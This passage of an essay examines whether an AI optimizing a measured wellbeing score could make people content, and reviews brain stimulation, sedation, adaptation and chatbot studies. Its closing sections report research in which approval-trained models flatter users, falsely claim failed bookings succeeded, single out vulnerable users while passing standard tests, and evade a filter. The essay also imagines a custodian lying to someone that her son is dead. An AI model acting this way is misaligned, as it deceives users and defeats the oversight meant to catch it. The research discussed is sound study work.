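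The resource model also assumes that the human's values stay fixed. If the custodian altered Marta so that she valued only contentment, her life would be worth 10 out of 10 by her new standard but 10 out of 20 by her old one. The theorems apply only to the old standard and give no reason to prefer it.

The statistical model assumes a fixed collection of plans and a fixed relationship between a plan's score and the lives people lead under it. Researchers could measure that relationship among ordinary people and still not know whether it holds for people whom a custodian had altered. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term extremal Goodhart for cases where optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces would be an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to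 extrapolating from data, and adds that it is hard to anticipate because the relationship between measure and goal can change sharply.

The custodian also changes the relationship between the measure and welfare as it works. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the system on the real goal, user satisfaction, and on a measure of it that underestimated how easily the user's tastes would shift. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version for the goal scored 56,539. They don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems. Even the "real" goal in their simulation counts satisfaction with the shifted tastes, so a custodian that was good at changing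 what Marta wanted would do well on both the measure and the goal.

Finally, the equation M = G + ξ assumes that the quality of Marta's life always contributes to her score, however large the error. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between selecting cases with a high score and intervening to produce one. Normally Marta's life affects her feelings, which affect her score. If the custodian types in the nines itself, it sets the score directly. If it gives her a drug that determines her mood, her feelings no longer depend on her life. Either way, the score stops carrying any information about her life.

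Manheim and Garrabrant note that intervening on the middle link may not affect the goal at all. Fixing Marta's mood would make her score useless as a measure, but the only harm to her would come from the drug or the custodian's neglect. This assumes that a drug can hold someone's mood at nine for decades, whatever happens in her life. We can't establish that this is possible in human brains from a theorem about proxies.

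## Whether lasting contentment can be produced directly in people

In the example with invented prices, drugs led Marta to sincerely report a nine on 999 evenings in 1,000. Nobody has run that experiment, but some past research and care resembles parts of it. Since the 1950s, researchers have put electrodes into the reward circuits of animals and patients. Nursing homes have used drugs to quiet their residents, and psychologists have followed people for years after a lasting loss to see whether their satisfaction returns. Electrodes, sedation and adaptation to loss can all change what a custodian would record about a person, but they differ in how much they change what the person feels.

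### Rats at the pedal

The psychologist James Olds discovered reward stimulation by accident. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) recounts that he noticed a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received an electric current deep in its brain. He and Peter Milner then built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current itself, and described the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), they reported 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds.

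*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described how hard rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Each press of a pedal gave the rat at most half a second of current. Without any current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in later hours. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, they often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats also endured more painful foot shocks to reach the current than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to reach food.

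The effect depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of having had enough. But a rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour to do so or all 24.

*Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) repeats a legend that the rats pressed until they died, but The Next Web notes that no rats died in the original experiments. In a 1971 study, however, rats did seem to starve themselves for the current, and *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) confirms that rats will choose it over food and water.

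### Wanting without liking

A rat that presses a pedal 2,000 times an hour evidently wants to press it again, but may not enjoy doing so. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach distinguish wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together but rely on partly separate brain systems, and an experimenter can increase one without the other.

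Rats can't describe their pleasures, so researchers watch how they react to tastes. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes or shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, one of the brain areas where rats work hardest to receive stimulation. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but they showed no more signs of enjoying sweet tastes than they did without stimulation, and some reacted as if the sugar were bitter.

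Dopamine, which many people think of as the brain's pleasure chemical, seems mostly to produce wanting rather than pleasure. Rats that have lost about 99 per cent of their dopamine still react normally to sugar. People with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give sweet tastes normal ratings. Some of these patients start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine, but they typically don't report intense pleasure from it.

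Researchers have found "hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre in size, where some drugs do increase liking. The one in the nucleus accumbens, a structure central to reward, takes up only about a tenth of that structure. An opioid injected there at least doubles a rat's pleased reactions to sugar, but the same drug injected further back in the accumbens halves them. Dopamine injected into the hotspot increases wanting but not liking. This hotspot and a second one nearby also depend on each other, since blocking either one stops an opioid from working in the other. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge calls the liking circuit small and "functionally fragile", in contrast to the robust circuit for wanting.

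These experiments mostly show that opioids increase the pleasure of sugar, not that they produce pleasure by themselves. Rats come to prefer a place where they have received such an injection, so the injection alone may be pleasant, but this preference could also reflect wanting rather than pleasure.

A custodian that stimulated people's brains crudely would therefore be more likely to produce craving than bliss. If it judged their welfare by their choices, it might not notice the difference. Marta could press a button all evening, and fight anyone who took it away, without enjoying any of it. The custodian would record an overwhelming preference for the button, though she would feel no better and might feel much worse.

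### Heath's patients

People can describe what electrical stimulation of their brain feels like, so their reports should show whether it produces lasting contentment. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in the early 1950s and later gave some of them buttons to stimulate their own brains. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain. Heath's group kept changing which part his lever and button stimulated.

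In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, also from 1963, Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient said that a button stimulating his septal region felt good, but he most often pressed a different one, which made him feel that he was about to recover a memory. He kept pressing it because he could never quite reach the memory.

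Heath's best-known subject was a 24-year-old gay man, known as patient B-19, whom he was trying to cure of depression and homosexuality. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 stimulated himself about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the current gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt this, because Heath never quoted the man as saying it felt pleasant. Heath did describe the man's growing desire for sex and for more stimulation.

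Heath's account of what B-19 felt is weak evidence without support from elsewhere. The missing quotation doesn't prove that B-19 felt no pleasure, and Heath was there to ask him. But Heath also convinced himself that the treatment had changed the man's sexuality, and there is no evidence that it did.

Surgeons who stimulated the same area to relieve severe pain saw milder effects. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that in 1967 only one of Gol's six patients got satisfactory relief, although all six tolerated the current well. Twelve of Schvarcz's 19 patients had partial relief, and stronger currents brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Tasker noted flushing, tingling and nausea.

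### Patients who asked for more

Surgeons use deep brain stimulation, a steady current from permanently implanted electrodes, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and sometimes psychiatric illness. Lone Frank's Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes the clearest case of induced happiness. A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. When he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

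| Volts | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At four volts the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik settled on three volts. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, and the man eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

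In this case, the patient himself reported that the current changed how he felt. But he was only one man, and he spent only minutes at the higher settings. Some of his happiness may have been relief, since his anxiety vanished at the same voltage. Raising the voltage to five volts brought most of the anxiety back, so a custodian couldn't simply turn up the current.

Other patients with electrodes in the accumbens felt nothing like this. In a 2008 German study, they usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. The researchers saw new desires in them but no sign of pleasure. One man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, and he went to see it the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier.

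Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease targets the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement, and raises patients' mood in roughly 4 to 15 per cent of cases. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, filmed this effect in a 73-year-old man. Soon after they switched on one extra electrode contact on the left side, his score on a scale where higher numbers mean a worse mood fell from 51 to −4, and he said he felt ecstatic. He also paced the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. In an earlier episode he had been unable to stop laughing but denied feeling euphoric, and he later described "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do".

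This mood can change for the worse. Another Parkinson's patient acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and went on shopping binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile, and began to believe her sons were plotting to take her money.

The nearest human counterpart to Olds's rats is a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain, whose case *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes as addiction to brain stimulation. Her electrode was in the thalamus, and the current also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She begged her relatives to keep the device from her and then demanded it back. She also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. Her pleas suggest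 that she was often miserable, even though a record of how much she used the device would have made her seem devoted to it.

### Whether the effect would wear off

Even an electric current that produced real pleasure would have to keep producing it for decades. Tolerance, the weakening of an effect as the body adjusts to its cause, could prevent that. With repeated opioid doses, the brain systems behind liking become less responsive, while those behind wanting can become more sensitive, so an addict may crave a drug more as he enjoys it less.

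Specialists disagree about how far this applies to electrodes. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that anyone who stimulates the reward system will end up with patients demanding more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer stimulates a bundle of fibres that runs through the reward circuit. He replied that he had never seen even mild mania from stimulation there, and that too much current felt at worst like too much coffee.

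Relief from illness can last. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) reports that six of Schläpfer's first seven patients improved within a week and were still better 12 to 33 weeks later. *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule* (2026) describes 30 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Of the 15 who had responded a year after surgery, 14 still met the standard for a response at their latest check, 3 to 21 years after the operation.

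The evidence on depression is weaker. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) reports that about half of 275 patients became long-term responders, but sponsors had halted the controlled trials. In one of these trials (Holtzheimer et al., 2017), 20 per cent of patients responded after six months of stimulation, compared with 17 per cent of those whose current was off. *Cost-effectiveness and threshold analysis of deep brain stimulation vs. treatment-as-usual* (2024) reports full remission in 24 per cent of 260 patients after one year and 37 per cent after five, though researchers had five-year data on only 30 people.

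None of these figures measures pleasure. Mayberg says that she brings her patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Her first patient felt a sudden calm in the operating theatre but lost it as soon as the current stopped. The lasting improvement in such patients came slowly, without euphoria. Conversely, one woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was delighted with her stimulator even though her symptoms hadn't improved.

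Pleasures tend to fade because the body develops tolerance through physical processes, such as removing receptors from the surface of a cell. A superintelligence might keep a pleasure intense by blocking these processes or by repeatedly moving the stimulation between sites. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to help aim electromagnetic fields at reward regions, which lie too deep for today's external devices to target precisely.

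There is also evidence that a person's genes can keep distress very low for decades. In 2019, Habib and colleagues described a 66-year-old Scottish woman who had felt almost no pain in her life and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had unusual variants in and near a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. She had also burnt herself and noticed only from the smell, and she was often forgetful.

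But her condition is hard to copy. Pfizer developed a drug that blocks the same enzyme, and it failed to relieve arthritis pain in a trial. She was also cheerful rather than constantly ecstatic, and she lived an ordinary life. Her case suggests that a superintelligence could permanently lower people's distress, probably by changing how their brains develop or regulate themselves. We don't know whether it could also keep them at a high level of pleasure. I would treat tolerance as an unsolved engineering problem rather than an insurmountable barrier.

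### Quieting nursing-home residents

A custodian that wanted only an absence of distress would have an easier task, and carers have already faced a similar one. Nursing home residents with dementia may shout, wander or hit out, and there are often too few staff to find out why. Antipsychotics, drugs developed for schizophrenia, can make these residents quieter. US law forbids nursing homes to drug residents for the convenience of staff, a practice known as chemical restraint.

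In 2011, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that 14 per cent of elderly nursing-home residents had Medicare claims for the newer antipsychotics in the first half of 2007. Of those claims, 88 per cent were for people with dementia, for whom the drugs carry an official warning of a higher risk of death. A 62-year-old woman in Texas told Human Rights Watch, for its 2018 report *"They Want Docile"*, that her drug made her sleep all the time and she had to ask people what day it was.

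The US Food and Drug Administration issued the warning in 2005, after reviewing 17 trials in elderly people with dementia. Over a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5 per cent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 2.6 per cent on a placebo. *The Dementia Antipsychotic Withdrawal Trial* (Ballard and colleagues, 2009) randomly assigned 165 people in British care homes either to stay on their antipsychotic or to switch to a placebo. Two years later, 46 per cent of those assigned to the antipsychotic were alive, compared with 71 per cent of those assigned to the placebo.

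Antipsychotics gave patients little relief. Schneider and colleagues tested three of them against a placebo in 421 people with Alzheimer's disease who were psychotic, aggressive or agitated, and published the results in 2006. Between 26 and 32 per cent improved on the drugs and 21 per cent on the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Some patients do benefit, especially those who are violent or terrified. But the drugs change recorded behaviour more reliably than they change how people feel, because a resident who has stopped shouting may be calm or may be too drowsy to shout about untreated pain.

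In 2012 the federal agency that runs Medicare began a campaign to reduce this prescribing. It published the share of each home's long-stay residents who were taking antipsychotics, and in 2015 added the figure to the star ratings that families use to choose a home. The figure excluded residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, who may need the drugs. Nationally, it fell from about 24 per cent in late 2011 to under 15 per cent.

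A home could improve its figure by taking residents off the drugs or by recording that they had schizophrenia. The New York Times reported in 2021 that one resident in nine had a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with about one person in 150 in the general population, although the illness almost always begins before the age of 40. Including residents with that diagnosis, at least 21 per cent were on antipsychotics. In 2022 the inspector general found that the number of residents recorded as having schizophrenia with no support in their Medicare history had risen by 194 per cent between 2015 and 2019. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of residents had an unsupported diagnosis of this kind.

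Homes also switched drugs. The inspector general found that between 2011 and 2019 the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics fell from 31 to 22 per cent, while the share on anticonvulsants, which can also sedate people, rose from 28 to 40 per cent. Some of the anticonvulsants will have been prescribed for epilepsy or pain. Still, the change looks much like the nearest unblocked strategy, with people doing the optimizing. In 2023 the agency began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses and lowering the ratings of homes that couldn't support them.

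The campaign had some success, since antipsychotic use fell even when everyone is counted. The homes also had motives that a custodian would lack, such as saving on staff. But they had doctors, inspectors, families and courts watching them, which a custodian would not have.

### Getting used to a loss

Marta might also become content without any drug, through hedonic adaptation, which is the tendency of people's happiness to drift back towards its usual level after something good or bad happens. If adaptation were complete, a custodian could take away almost anything from her and her happiness would eventually recover.

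Much of the idea's fame comes from Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). The 29 accident victims, who had been paralysed, rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.82. The victims' rating surprised people because it was above the midpoint, but they were clearly less happy than the comparison group, although popular accounts often say they were as happy as anyone else. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting.

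Later researchers used annual surveys of the same people. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled. Their life satisfaction dropped substantially and recovered little over the following years. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) found more recovery in British data, about half of the drop for moderate disability and a third for severe. Widowed people in Germany took an average of seven or eight years to return to near their earlier level of satisfaction. People who lost their jobs didn't fully regain their earlier satisfaction even after finding new ones.

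Unemployment may be the closest of these to life under a custodian, because most people would have nothing important to do. This is evidence that people would not easily be content. But Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed Britons were less unhappy when more people around them were also unemployed, and under a custodian everyone would be in the same position.

Some people adapt to losses that most would think unbearable. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy, and those who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. Only about half of the people contacted replied, and the unhappiest may well be among those who didn't. Many of the happy respondents had families, and they may have found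 things to value that healthy people overlook, so we shouldn't assume that they had merely lowered their standards.

Hope can slow adaptation. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith and colleagues followed patients whose surgeons had rerouted their bowels to an opening in the abdomen. Patients who knew the change was permanent grew more satisfied with life over six months, but those who expected a reversal did not. A custodian that learned this might falsely tell Marta that her son was dead. She would grieve, but after some years her scores might be higher than if she had kept waiting for him to visit.

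### Preferences that shrink

Adaptation can change what people want as well as how they feel. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a study of adaptive preferences, takes its title from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have. The fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes and isn't aware of the change, so its contentment is sincere.

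The economist Amartya Sen thought this made satisfaction a poor guide to the well-being of deprived people. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he cites a survey of health near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, though widows were among the worst off in that society. Sen thought the women had learned not to expect good health or to see their condition as something to complain about.

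The survey doesn't show whether the widows felt well. They may have felt as ill as the men but meant something different by "indifferent", in which case only their answers differed. They may also have thought it unwise to complain to an official. The philosopher Serene Khader warns against assuming that deprived women have distorted desires when they may be making the best of bad options. Marta's sincere nine is similarly ambiguous, since her evenings could have become more pleasant or she could have forgotten what a ten was like.

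Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes a case where such adaptation ended. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh in southern India, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust, after which they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. A custodian relying on low expectations would need to keep people from that kind of encouragement, and from books, old films and, for the first few generations, grandparents who remembered how people used to live.

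### What a custodian would still have to invent

Of the three routes, lowering expectations is the closest to something that already makes large numbers of people sincerely content. Sedation makes people quiet but often harms their health. Electrodes have made a few patients briefly happy, but they have also caused considerable agitation and craving. Present evidence therefore suggests that the example's invented prices put drugs and persuasion in the wrong order. Persuasion has more support, although no method known today is nearly as reliable as the example assumed both to be.

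To make stimulation that reliable, a custodian would need a method that increased liking without runaway wanting, worked in nearly everyone, and kept working for a lifetime while people ate, slept and stayed well enough to answer the question each evening. The Scottish woman's case makes part of this plausible. Nothing in neuroscience rules out the rest, and a superintelligence could run experiments that no ethics committee would allow. But this argument depends on what such an AI might discover, so it deserves less confidence than the evidence about nursing homes, where people with ordinary drugs and incentives have already met a standard of quiet without making anyone's life better.

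## What AI systems trained on approval do to their users

In the nursing homes, people were trying to get a good rating. Chatbots are the closest machine equivalent, because developers train them partly on the approval of users and paid raters. This training can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right, though some sycophancy may come from the human text that models learn from first. Researchers have tested how training on approval changes a chatbot's behavior, and since 2025 several groups have run randomized trials on how chatbots affect people.

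### Thumbs-up from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot would learn from users' ratings alone. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made replies like the approved ones more likely. The study used four kinds of conversation.

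| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot that they want to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Support for the plan | Encourage it, and sometimes explain how |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
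| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that real users of a therapy chatbot wouldn't all reward it for endorsing drug use, so they had most of their simulated users rate sensibly and only a few reward harmful support. Even when those few made up 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave them harmful support, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference from the original model, probably because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

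Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the chatbot's test scores, so it looked safer than it was. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to catch. This is a small-scale example of the nearest unblocked strategy. The chatbot didn't need to plan it, because its replies varied at random and training reinforced the ones that pleased users and got past the filter.

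Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and quite often it proposed to manipulate or deceive the user for that purpose. This is a reason to distrust a custodian's own account of its motives. It doesn't prove that the model had a misguided wish to help, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

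The experiment had no real users, and its designers chose ratings that rewarded harm. They call the situation about trying something harmful, one of four, unrealistic. They also trained the chatbot to please users over only the next turn or two. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The results are good evidence that training on ratings will find a weakness if the ratings contain one, but they don't show how often real people's ratings do.

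### Advice that agrees

The best-known case with real users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter them. A small group of users liked the update in testing, and automated tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

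ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Training on approval probably made the model more flattering, and OpenAI then mistook approval of that model for evidence that it was ready.

Other companies' models also flatter people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said that 51 per cent of these writers weren't at fault.

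In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have kept the sycophantic version.

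Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not their later behavior. They had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from their comparison chatbot challenging people, rather than from the flattery.

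A flattering adviser is not necessarily worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people consulted a chatbot whose language was measurably sycophantic. On average, they became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Their choices also moved closer together, although critics had feared that flattery would drive people apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect. The researchers found little sign that users' preferences were pushing the market towards more distorting chatbots, but they say flattery may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identities, such as politics.

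According to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), users are unlikely to notice flattery. If so, they can't be relied on to correct for it or to penalise it in their ratings.

### What people rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in ordinary use. They used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for their potential to disempower the user. A conversation had this potential if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's value judgements, or act in ways that didn't fit their own values.

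Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (roughly 8 per cent) than in those about software (below 1 per cent). In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it wrote out complete romantic messages for people to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

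The graders found signs of actual, rather than potential, harm in a small share of conversations. In 0.048 per cent, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was also above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values.

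The low ratings partly result from the method, since the graders often identified such actions by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Most of the people in those conversations went on believing what Claude had confirmed, so they had no reason to complain. Marta would be in the same position as long as she believed in her son's letters.

Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. They also saw the share of disempowering conversations rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether the models or the people rating them had changed.

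Instead of training on raw ratings, developers commonly use a preference model, an automated scorer that has learned which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the scorer pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies didn't change much as the samples grew. Unlike users, who seemed to prefer such replies, the scorer didn't favour them, but it didn't steer the model away from them either.

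### Advice that people follow

An AI could both please people and improve their lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o did both. They asked most of their 2,302 UK participants to spend 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with it. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did about 60 per cent of the control group, who had also picked up suggestions. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Yet those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, and no better or worse at the follow-up.

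People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who ignored it. But the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the most likely explanation is that people who were ready to make a change were also more likely to feel better.

Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the results can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The trial also covered only one session, relied on participants' own reports of what they did, and used a filter to block harmful advice. Within those limits, GPT-4o strongly influenced what people did but had no detectable lasting effect, good or bad, on how they felt compared with a chat about hobbies.

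### Warmth over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They also ran two randomized trials. In the main one, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

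The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with an adjustable level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts. At a setting of −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. At +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and tried hard to befriend the user.

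In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. People liked moderate warmth most, at about +0.5, and the warmest setting put some of them off. They never found the warm versions clearly more helpful than the cold ones.

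Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week people rated how sad they had felt when their conversations ended, and over the month those with relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher. Sadness rose in every group but faster in theirs, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. They also became keener on having an AI companion in future. At the end, everyone could spend a little longer saying goodbye, and 44 per cent did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, though Kirk and colleagues hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random.

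They compare this to the way wanting can outlast liking in the brain. About 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when people also discussed emotional subjects. But "wanting" here means reporting some sadness at a goodbye, which is much milder than the wanting of a rat that presses a pedal for 26 hours.

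The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. The trial was large enough that any benefit or harm was probably smaller than about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. People's mood straight after a conversation was 2.5 points higher with these versions, but this advantage shrank. People who talked about emotional matters finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics.

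Agreement may keep its appeal longer than friendliness. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either go without a chatbot or have 12 conversations over three weeks with one that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, whereas this feeling faded in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

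The people with the sycophantic chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. They seem to have been less satisfied partly because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, so those people compared less favourably.

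In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and the rest chose one of the others. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

Three studies from September 2026 extend this work. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them, so an AI may not need to learn much about someone to become their confidant.

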